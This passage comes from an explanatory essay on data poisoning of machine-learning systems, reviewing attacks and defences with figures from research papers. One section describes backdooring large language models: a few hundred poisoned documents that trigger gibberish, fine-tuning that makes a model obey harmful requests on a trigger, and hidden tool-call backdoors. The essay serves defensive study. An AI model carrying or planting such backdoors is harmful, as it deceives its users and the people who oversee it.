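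The attacker must calculate how a small change to a poisoned example would alter the trained model, which is hard because the poison affects the loss on V only through training. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solved this problem in 2012 for support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. A trained support vector machine satisfies known equations, so the attacker can calculate the effect of each change exactly. In tests on handwritten digits with 100 training images, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Jagielski and colleagues (2018) developed a similar attack on linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a drug dose or a house price. Their attack raised prediction errors more than an adaptation of the earlier method did.

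In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) repeated the attack with larger training sets, keeping the poison at 3%, and found that it became less effective as the set grew. Percentages from small experiments, such as the 1% for digits (only one image in 100), therefore shouldn't be applied to a mail provider with millions of examples.

### Broad damage to neural networks

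Lu and colleagues then attacked neural networks trained on full-sized image collections. They assumed the attacker knew the training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Their method trains a second network to generate all the poisoned images together, because optimising them one by one is very slow. An older method took 2,153 hours to poison a digit classifier and reduced its accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points.

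Their own method did better, but the damage was still small. A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) reported a much stronger attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the attacker added three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Label flipping | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
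|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 |

The 2023 attack starts at the end. The attacker first damages a trained model by changing its parameters directly, then looks for poison that would make ordinary training arrive at the same damaged model. Training stops when the pulls of all the examples on the parameters balance. To make it stop at the damaged model, the poison has to cancel the pull of the clean data:

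g(D) + r·g(P) = 0

In this equation, *g* is the average pull, or gradient, at the damaged model, and *r* is the number of poisoned examples for each clean one. In two-class logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, a poisoned example can pull in the direction the attacker needs with a strength of at most about 0.28. If the clean data pull the other way with an average strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones to produce the damaged model, no matter which algorithm generates the poison.

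Least-squares regression has no such threshold. Because it squares each error, an example's influence can grow without limit as the example becomes more extreme, so even a tiny share of poisoned data can produce any target model. For the same reason, extreme traffic volumes distorted the variance in the backbone detector but hardly affected the median.

Lu and colleagues estimated thresholds of about 1 to 2.5 poisoned images per clean image for the damaged models in their experiments. The minimum they could prove was about 4 times lower for most of the models and 11 times lower for one. An attacker below the threshold can still do harm, as the 3% results show, but extra poison brings diminishing returns. With as many poisoned images as clean ones, ResNet-18 lost 18.33 points, only 4.6 more than at 3%.

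The attack was also stronger because it could use unrealistic images. When Lu and colleagues restricted the poisoned digits to the range of values found in the clean ones, the convolutional network lost 5.87 points instead of 9.55, and logistic regression lost about half as much. An attacker who poisons a traffic detector or malware scanner faces similar restrictions if the poison has to be a valid packet or a file that runs.

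Most image classifiers would still be useful after a loss of 6 points, so this is good evidence that the broad kind of availability attack is hard to carry out on neural networks. It is less reassuring for a filter that blocks what it flags. If an office received equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, and the same loss fell entirely on the legitimate mail, the filter would block about 12% of it. The image experiments don't show how easily an attacker could direct the errors this way.

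### Why an exception costs less than a new boundary

An attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour has to overcome the clean examples that support it, but one who wants a single exception can choose an unusual kind of input that has no clean examples.

Suppose a detector has 100,000 training flows, including 5,000 port scans, which probe a machine for open services. It gives each new flow the majority label among the most similar training flows. An attacker who wants it to accept port scans in general has to add more than 5,000 port scans labelled benign, about 5% of the enlarged training set. But if the attacker only needs it to accept scans with one packet setting that legitimate traffic never uses, ten such scans labelled benign may be enough.

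The same difference affects the training of a neural network, even though the network doesn't take a majority vote. A rule that accepts all port scans gets 5,000 clean examples wrong, which raises the training loss, while one that accepts only scans with the odd setting gets every example right, including the poisoned ones. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce the exception, and the attacker doesn't need to outweigh the clean data.

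This exception is a backdoor, and the odd setting is its trigger. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) measured how little poisoned data a backdoor requires. They trained a neural network on a public collection of network flows, each described by more than 80 features, and poisoned some of the flows by altering a feature such as the time between packets. Their headline figure is 0.001% of the training data. The detailed results for brute-force password guessing were as follows.

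| Share of flows poisoned | Poisoned flows per million | Success rate of the trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% |

For this type of attack, poisoning 0.001% of the training data produced a backdoor that usually failed, and the attacker needed two to five times as much for a dependable one. Other triggers worked better. Timing features were more effective than packet-rate features, and altering two rate features together brought the success rate close to 100% even at the lowest poisoning levels tested. In another test with two altered features, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%, so routine testing would not reveal the backdoor. These results come from one dataset and one network design, but even the largest of these shares is far below the 3% used against image classifiers.

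The attacker needs little data but may find it hard to get that data into the training set. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of intrusion detection, points out that the attacker must both insert the trigger and change the label. It suggests that the attacker could publish a poisoned dataset for the victim to download, or bribe a company that labels data. Inserting fifty mislabelled flows per million might therefore be harder than sending the hundred emails of the dictionary attack, which anyone can do.

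### A few hundred documents

Results for large language models suggest that even a tiny percentage of the training data can be more than a backdoor requires. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models also received more training text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter in the standard runs. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

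Souly and colleagues tried to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack never succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the required share fell by a factor of more than 20 while the number of documents stayed the same.

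The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't directly contradict what the model has learned.

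The gibberish attack gives a useless answer to anyone whose prompt contains the trigger and a normal answer to everyone else, so it denies service selectively. NIST's scheme would class it as an integrity attack because it is a backdoor, even though users who encounter the trigger lose the service. The blocked bid was similarly hard to classify.

An attacker who wants to deny service to other people usually can't add a rare phrase to their messages or traffic, so the trigger would have to be something already there, such as a competitor's name. But the clean training data may also contain that name, with normal responses or correct labels, so blocking a well-known competitor would probably take more poison than the smallest amounts reported for backdoors. In the SpamBayes example, 100 attack messages turned a word with ten legitimate uses into evidence of spam but failed with a word that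 had 500.

Later work supports, with some limits, the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples and was not consistently related to their share of the data. But clean examples did help to keep the backdoor hidden. When they were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors appeared in no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. Using too much poisoned data risks changing the model's general behaviour, which would reveal the attack.

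More complicated behaviour seems to need much more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports tests on another 4-billion-parameter model, this time with poison in the original training text. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. When the poison made up 0.1% of the text, ten times the share of the 50,000 documents, the success rate after further training was 20% to 24%. The researchers ran each test only once, so the figures are uncertain, but 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor.

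Souly and colleagues had left open both this question and whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that companies do before releasing a model. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

### Why 1% was enough for SpamBayes

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes doesn't seem to fit this pattern, because it did broad damage with only 1% of the training messages. SpamBayes calculates each word's score from counts alone and never checks whether the scores classify the training mail correctly. A neural network would have had some protection, since its training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce errors. If poison caused it to misclassify thousands of legitimate messages, training would shift the parameters back to reduce those errors.

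The attacker could therefore change each word's score separately, and one message could change tens of thousands of scores, mostly for rare words for which the clean data held little evidence. The attacker's share of the training data was also far larger than 1% when measured in words. In the Usenet version of the attack, it was about three-quarters.

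## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A filter that misclassifies a third of legitimate mail will do badly on any reasonable test, so the owner should notice a successful dictionary attack. NIST still considers detection at the testing or deployment stage "less desirable" than keeping poisoned data out of the training set. By then the owner has already trained the model, and users may be losing mail.

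### What it takes to notice and recover

To measure false positives, an owner needs legitimate examples with labels that the attacker could not influence. If users' reports supply both the training and test labels, fake reports will corrupt both. Someone therefore has to label the test messages by hand, and a small test set may not be enough. For example, a filter might normally block 1% of legitimate mail, but 3% after an attack. On 100 legitimate test messages, the clean filter will make three or more mistakes about 8% of the time, and the poisoned one will make fewer than three about 42% of the time. With 1,000 messages, the expected number of mistakes rises from 10 to 30, so the change is easy to detect.

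The test messages also have to resemble current mail, so the owner has to keep replacing them. Even a large and recent set won't reveal an attack on one supplier's bid, because the bid isn't in it.

An owner who retrains weekly but tests monthly could lose mail for weeks before finding out. Testing each new filter before it replaces the old one is safer. Recovery requires a saved copy of a filter from before the attack, preferably with its training data.

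Accuracy figures don't help detect a well-made backdoor. Spelter and colleagues looked for the triggers of their own backdoors by changing one traffic feature at a time and measuring how easily each change made attack traffic pass as benign. This test alone was inconclusive because clean detectors are also very sensitive to some features. In one case, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st, but it ranked first after they compared the results with those of a baseline detector trained on a small set of data they assumed to be clean.

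They then removed the neurons that responded most to the trigger and briefly retrained the detector on clean data. In one test this cut the trigger's success rate from 79% to 1%. In another, with slightly more poison, the rate fell only from 100% to 26%. Like the accuracy tests, both the diagnosis and the repair depended on trusted data.

### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures the harm that a message does before the filter learns from it. (NIST's taxonomy wrongly expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest".) For each new message, the owner does the following:

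1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail as a miniature training set, and another 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and a second on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this for five random draws and average the results. If the new message does too much harm, leave it out of training.

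This example uses a tiny training set so that a single message has a visible effect. With the SpamBayes settings used earlier, a word scores 0.25 if it occurs in one of ten legitimate messages and in no spam. One dictionary message labelled as spam raises the score to 0.48, which the filter treats as neutral. In a training set of 10,000 messages, the same message would raise the score of a word equally common in legitimate mail only from 0.001 to 0.003.

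Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, repeating each test 15 times. Each dictionary message caused the filter to misclassify an average of at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, out of roughly 25 in the validation set. Ordinary spam messages caused at most 4.4 more such errors on average. A cut-off between these two numbers caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

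Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They found no wrongly rejected messages among 120, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, and the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 might close in a larger sample. An attacker who knew about the defence could also split the dictionary into ten parts and send each in a separate message, so that each message did less harm. They did not test this attack, which would take about ten times as many messages.

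RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. The validation set contains past mail, but a focused attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet. If none of the 50 validation messages mentions the rival bidder's products, raising the scores of those product names doesn't change the filter's test results. The filter's owner could add mock bids to the validation set, but would first have to guess which future messages someone might want to block.

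Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* that RONI also needs clean training mail to start with. If the original training mail already contains attack messages, the owner doesn't know which messages to test against which, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

An alternative defence is to let the filter learn two separate word profiles for spam. An algorithm repeatedly assigns each spam message to the profile that fits it better and recalculates both profiles. The filter uses the second profile only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Messages designed to make ordinary words look like spam should collect in one profile, and the filter's owner discards the profile whose messages look mostly like legitimate mail.

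Miller and colleagues trained a filter on about 8,000 legitimate and 8,000 spam messages, then added up to 100,000 attack messages made of words drawn from legitimate mail. A standard filter's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 20,000 attack messages. The two-profile filter's accuracy stayed at around 90% when the attack came during retraining. When the attack was hidden in the original training data, the two-profile filter did about as well as the standard one against small attacks and much better against large ones. The attack relied on large numbers of messages no longer than ordinary spam, so the results don't show how well the defence would work against a hundred messages that each contain a whole dictionary.

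### Moving the thresholds

A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail. If it raised them all by similar amounts, the filter could still separate the two classes by using higher thresholds. Nelson and colleagues tested this idea by training SpamBayes on half of the available mail and using it to score the other half. For any threshold *t*, they calculated

g(t) = S / (S + L)

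where *S* is the number of spam messages that score below *t*, and *L* the number of legitimate messages that score above it. As *t* rises, *g* climbs from 0 to 1. They put the lower threshold where *g* reached 0.05 and the upper one where it reached 0.95, and also tried 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, the poisoned filter never classified legitimate mail as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it marked almost all the spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the training messages. The attack can raise a low score much more than a high one. In the earlier example, it moved a rare legitimate word from 0.05 to 0.90, while a word that already scores 0.95 has little room to rise. Legitimate messages therefore score close to spam, and an upper threshold high enough to keep them out of the spam folder keeps out almost all the spam as well.

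The defence prevents an availability violation in the narrow sense but not in the broad one, since a user who has to sort nearly all the spam by hand gains little from the filter. For an office that can't risk losing an order, it may still be a good emergency measure while someone cleans the training data.

### Removing suspicious examples

RONI and the two-profile filter are forms of data sanitisation, which means removing suspected poison before training. According to NIST, Cretu and colleagues proposed the first such method for unlabelled data in 2008, for detectors that examine network packets. The detector's owner splits the training data into subsets, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on which data look abnormal. This method does not need a separate set of clean data, which is why *WAPP* follows the same principle.

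If each subset covers one day of traffic, for example, an exploit sent only on Tuesday will look abnormal to the models trained on the other days, and they will outvote Tuesday's model. If the attacker sends it every day, it will be in every subset, and all the models may accept it. The defence will also flag legitimate traffic that is rare, such as a tax return that the office files once a year.

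Other methods remove outliers, examples that lie unusually far from the rest of their class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much damage an attacker could still do after this step. They treated each example as a point in space and removed points that were too far from the centre of their class. They also removed points that were too far out along the line between the two class centres.

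Testing this defence against a few known attacks would not rule out a better one. Steinhardt and colleagues instead calculated a limit that covers every attack of a given size. For any set of model parameters *w*, let

U(w) = (average loss of w on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of w on any example that passes the filter)

where ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Training chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss, so that loss cannot exceed *U* for any *w*, whatever poison the attacker chooses. The *w* that makes *U* smallest gives the tightest limit. The limit is approximate, because it assumes that losses on new data will be close to losses on the training data, and that the filter removes few important clean examples.

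They first assumed that the owner knew the true centres of the classes. With 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, no attack could push the error above 7% for a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens, or above 10% for one that distinguished dogs from fish. The worst attack they found caused an error of 4%. Text was much harder to protect. Adding 3% poison raised the error of a classifier of film reviews from 12% to 23%, because the reviews contained almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker many ways to disguise the poison.

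In practice, the owner must estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. The ones and sevens were still safe with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the error reached 40% because the attacker's examples had shifted the estimated centres and, as a result, the boundary of what the filter accepted. The certificates are also meant for choosing a defence at the design stage, since the calculation requires clean data. They limit only the total error, so if half of an office's mail is legitimate, a 7% limit would still allow the filter to block 14% of the legitimate mail.

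In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked five outlier filters, including the two from the earlier paper. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. Despite the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. Older attacks, which did not account for such filters, were ineffective against them.

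Some outlier filters reject an example that is far from its nearest neighbours. The attacker gets past these by placing the poisoned examples close together. Koh and colleagues proved that this need not weaken an attack on common linear classifiers, because copies of two distinct examples, one in each class, can do as much damage as any more varied set. The attacker can add a little random variation to the copies so that the owner can't simply delete duplicates. Other filters reject examples that are far from the centre of their class. A small share of poison can barely move that centre, so the attacker searches for the most harmful examples that are still close enough to pass.

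The classifier had 4,137 clean training messages, so 3% poison added about 124 more. A filter that removes 5% of the combined data discards about 213 messages, all of them clean if all the poison gets through. Koh and colleagues mention that an attacker might choose poison that makes the filter discard particularly useful examples, but they didn't test this.

The attack has limits. The classifier saw only word counts, and a person reading the poisoned messages might find them nonsensical. The results also don't distinguish blocked legitimate mail from admitted spam. But they are strong evidence against assuming that poison looks unusual.

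An owner can fix in advance what an outlier filter accepts as normal, so that an attacker cannot shift it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses such filters, built from an initial clean dataset that the attacker cannot touch. It proves that, under certain conditions, a strict enough threshold prevents the attacker from producing some harmful models, however many examples they send, but a fixed filter goes out of date as the data change.

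### Limiting each example to one vote

Another defence limits how much poisoned examples can affect the result once they are in the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into partitions, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A hash function assigns each example to a partition by turning the example's content into a number. Adding a poisoned example can change only the model trained on its partition, so it can change at most one vote.

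Consider a mail filter made of 50 such models. A message arrives, and 38 models vote to deliver it while 12 vote to block it. If the attacker had changed 12 votes, the result would still be 26 to 24 for delivery. With 13 changed votes it would be a tie, and with 14 the filter would block the message. In general, if *a* models vote for the winning verdict and *b* against it, the verdict is safe from any number of poisoned examples below

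(a − b) / 2

and from exactly that number if ties go its way. An owner who cares most about availability can have ties count as "deliver".

| Votes to deliver | Votes to block | Poisoned messages tolerated if ties block | If ties deliver |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0 | 24 | 25 |
| 38 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 30 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 26 | 24 | 0 | 1 |

The same argument applies to a filter that may already be poisoned. If the owner sees a vote of 38 to 12 and the training data contain no more than 12 poisoned messages, a filter trained without them would have given the same verdict. The owner can therefore calculate the guarantee for every live message without any clean data, which Steinhardt and colleagues' method does not allow.

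The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poisoned messages contain. Even a very long message changes only one vote. Unlike RONI, the vote also protects previously unseen mail, including a rival's bid. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that such defences cover backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

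A guarantee against 12 poisoned messages would not cover the dictionary attack, though, which used 101, about 1% of the training mail. The hash function would spread these over more than 40 of the 50 partitions. To tolerate 101 poisoned messages, the filter would need at least 202 models in unanimous agreement, each trained on only about 50 messages. Few of these training sets would contain any of the office's rarer words. If the filter keeps all its old mail, an attacker who adds one message a week will also exceed the limit of 12 in the thirteenth week.

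The protection that Levine and Feizi could guarantee depended on the task. For at least half of the test images, they could guarantee the verdict against more than 500 added images (about 0.8% of the training set) when classifying handwritten digits, but against only nine (about 0.02%) when classifying small photographs. The difference arises because photographs are harder to learn from a small partition of the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) states that voting defences in general require the poisoned examples to be few compared with the whole training set.

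Some of this cost may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioned voting is within a constant factor of the best possible protection, if each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data and the paper's unproven conjecture holds. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by training more models on overlapping sets of partitions. Each poisoned example then reaches several models, but two may reach some of the same ones, so their combined damage can be less than the sum of their separate damage.

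A verdict can be wrong even with such a guarantee, which means only that a few poisoned messages did not cause it. If 45 of the 50 models wrongly vote to block a genuine order, the filter will block it.

### How a large provider limits the damage

Bursztein, who helped defend Gmail against the attempts to skew its filter, recommends several simpler measures. The first is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or IP addresses can supply. The owner can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. A cap would stop one disgruntled employee from turning the filter against a supplier. It does less against someone who buys accounts in bulk, because 20,000 accounts limited to five reports each can still supply 100,000 reports.

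Bursztein also advises keeping a fixed "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly before launch. The owner can also run the new classifier on the same live traffic as the current one, without acting on the new one's verdicts, and see where their verdicts differ. This comparison doesn't require labels. If the new filter would block 3% of the mail that the current one delivers, someone can read a sample of that mail before any user loses it. The comparison is less useful against slow poisoning, because each version differs only slightly from the one before.

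When feedback could lead to penalties, he advises against letting reports trigger them directly. The provider should first check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. For example, if a hundred accounts report a merchant's newsletter as spam on the same afternoon, the provider would check the accounts before blocking the merchant. This delay also lets genuine spam through for longer.

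These recommendations come from experience with real attackers, which most of the research lacks, but Bursztein gives no figures for how much any of these measures helped. They suit a provider with millions of users better than a small office. An office filter that learns from incoming junk mail can't usefully cap how much each sender contributes to its training data, because a spammer can invent a new sender address for every message.

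### A trust filter for a learning firewall

*WAPP* measures the benefits and drawbacks of a defence on the same system. Its firewall has seven checks on its training data. Some discard individual requests, for instance if existing signatures flag them or the website responds with an error. Others stop the firewall from writing a rule for a page until the page has received at least 50 requests, from at least 50 addresses, over at least 12 hours. The last check, the 90% rule described earlier, excludes special characters that aren't common enough in a field.

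The researchers tested the filter on 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests. Their resilience score is 100% minus the combined score from the earlier poisoning test, so a higher score is better.

| Training data | Attacks admitted | Rules that admit an attack | Resilience score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No trust filter | 35% | 73% | 53% |
| Older profiling method, for comparison | 29% | 55% | 62% |
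| All seven trust signals | 9% | 11% | 90% |

The 90% rule contributed most, and capping the number of requests from each address contributed nothing. In this test the filtered firewall blocked only 2% of legitimate requests, but those requests contained little free text.

The result was very different in free-text fields. With the trust filter on, the firewall admitted no attacks at any poisoning level up to 10%, but it blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test. The defence alone had caused an availability violation in the narrow sense. The firewall rejected "Great product, arrived on time!", for example, because most comments contain no exclamation mark and more than half contain no comma.

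The researchers reduced this problem by lowering the 90% requirement. At 10%, the firewall accepted all 43 usernames in another test and still blocked all 13 real attacks, although it admitted two of four harmless probes. But the lower setting makes poisoning much easier. If 990 honest values contain no quotation marks, an attacker would need to add 8,910 requests containing one to reach 90%, but only 110 to reach 10%. In *WAPP*'s test of an attacker who adapts to the defence, the attacker sent requests from 60 addresses over more than 12 hours and got the target character into at most 50% of the values. That is too few under the 90% rule but more than enough under a 10% rule, so the test doesn't establish whether the lower setting is safe.

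An administrator can instead permit characters one at a time. Once the administrator allowed full stops, the firewall accepted "Great product. Thanks" but still blocked an attack that needed a slash. This works well, but someone has to decide on every character for every field, which is much of the work that automatic learning was supposed to save.

### Adapting to change or resisting poison

These defences all restrict what a filter learns from new data, and much of that data is legitimate. For example, a detector might discard the most unusual 5% of each week's 10,000 connections before it retrains. If the office adopts a new payroll service that makes 300 connections a week unlike any in the training data, all 300 may well be among the 500 discarded. The service would then be just as unfamiliar to the detector the following week, and the detector could go on blocking it for as long as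 the owner keeps the same settings. The detector would also discard the first examples of a new attack, so it would not learn to recognise that attack either.

Robust methods such as ANTIDOTE, the backbone-traffic detector based on medians, reduce the influence of extreme values instead of discarding data. This helps if the extreme values are poison, but not if traffic has really changed.

An owner can also retrain rarely, on data that someone has checked by hand. The choice between this and frequent automatic retraining depends on how fast the data drift and how quickly the owner notices an attack. Suppose a freshly trained filter blocks 1% of legitimate mail, drift adds a quarter of a percentage point each week, and a successful attack raises the figure to 36% until the owner finds it. The table shows the average loss over a year.

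| Policy | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---:|
| Retrain weekly, no attack | 1.1% |
| Retrain weekly, one attack found after a week | 1.8% |
| Retrain every six months on checked data, no attack | 4.3% |
| Retrain weekly, one attack found after ten weeks | 7.8% |

With these invented figures, avoiding retraining does more harm than an attack that the owner notices promptly, but less than one that goes unnoticed for ten weeks. The case for frequent retraining is stronger when drift is faster. A compromise is to wait four weeks before training on new mail, which gives users time to complain and staff time to correct labels. In the example, this delay would add one percentage point to the loss from drift.

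A better defence would separate poison from ordinary changes in mail. Miller and colleagues expect poison to resemble legitimate mail more closely than new kinds of spam do, so a filter that kept a separate word profile for each might tell them apart. They leave this for future work. Spam that imitates ordinary invoices would be difficult to classify this way, because it resembles legitimate mail even though it isn't meant to poison the filter. A filter that discarded it as poison would not learn to stop it.
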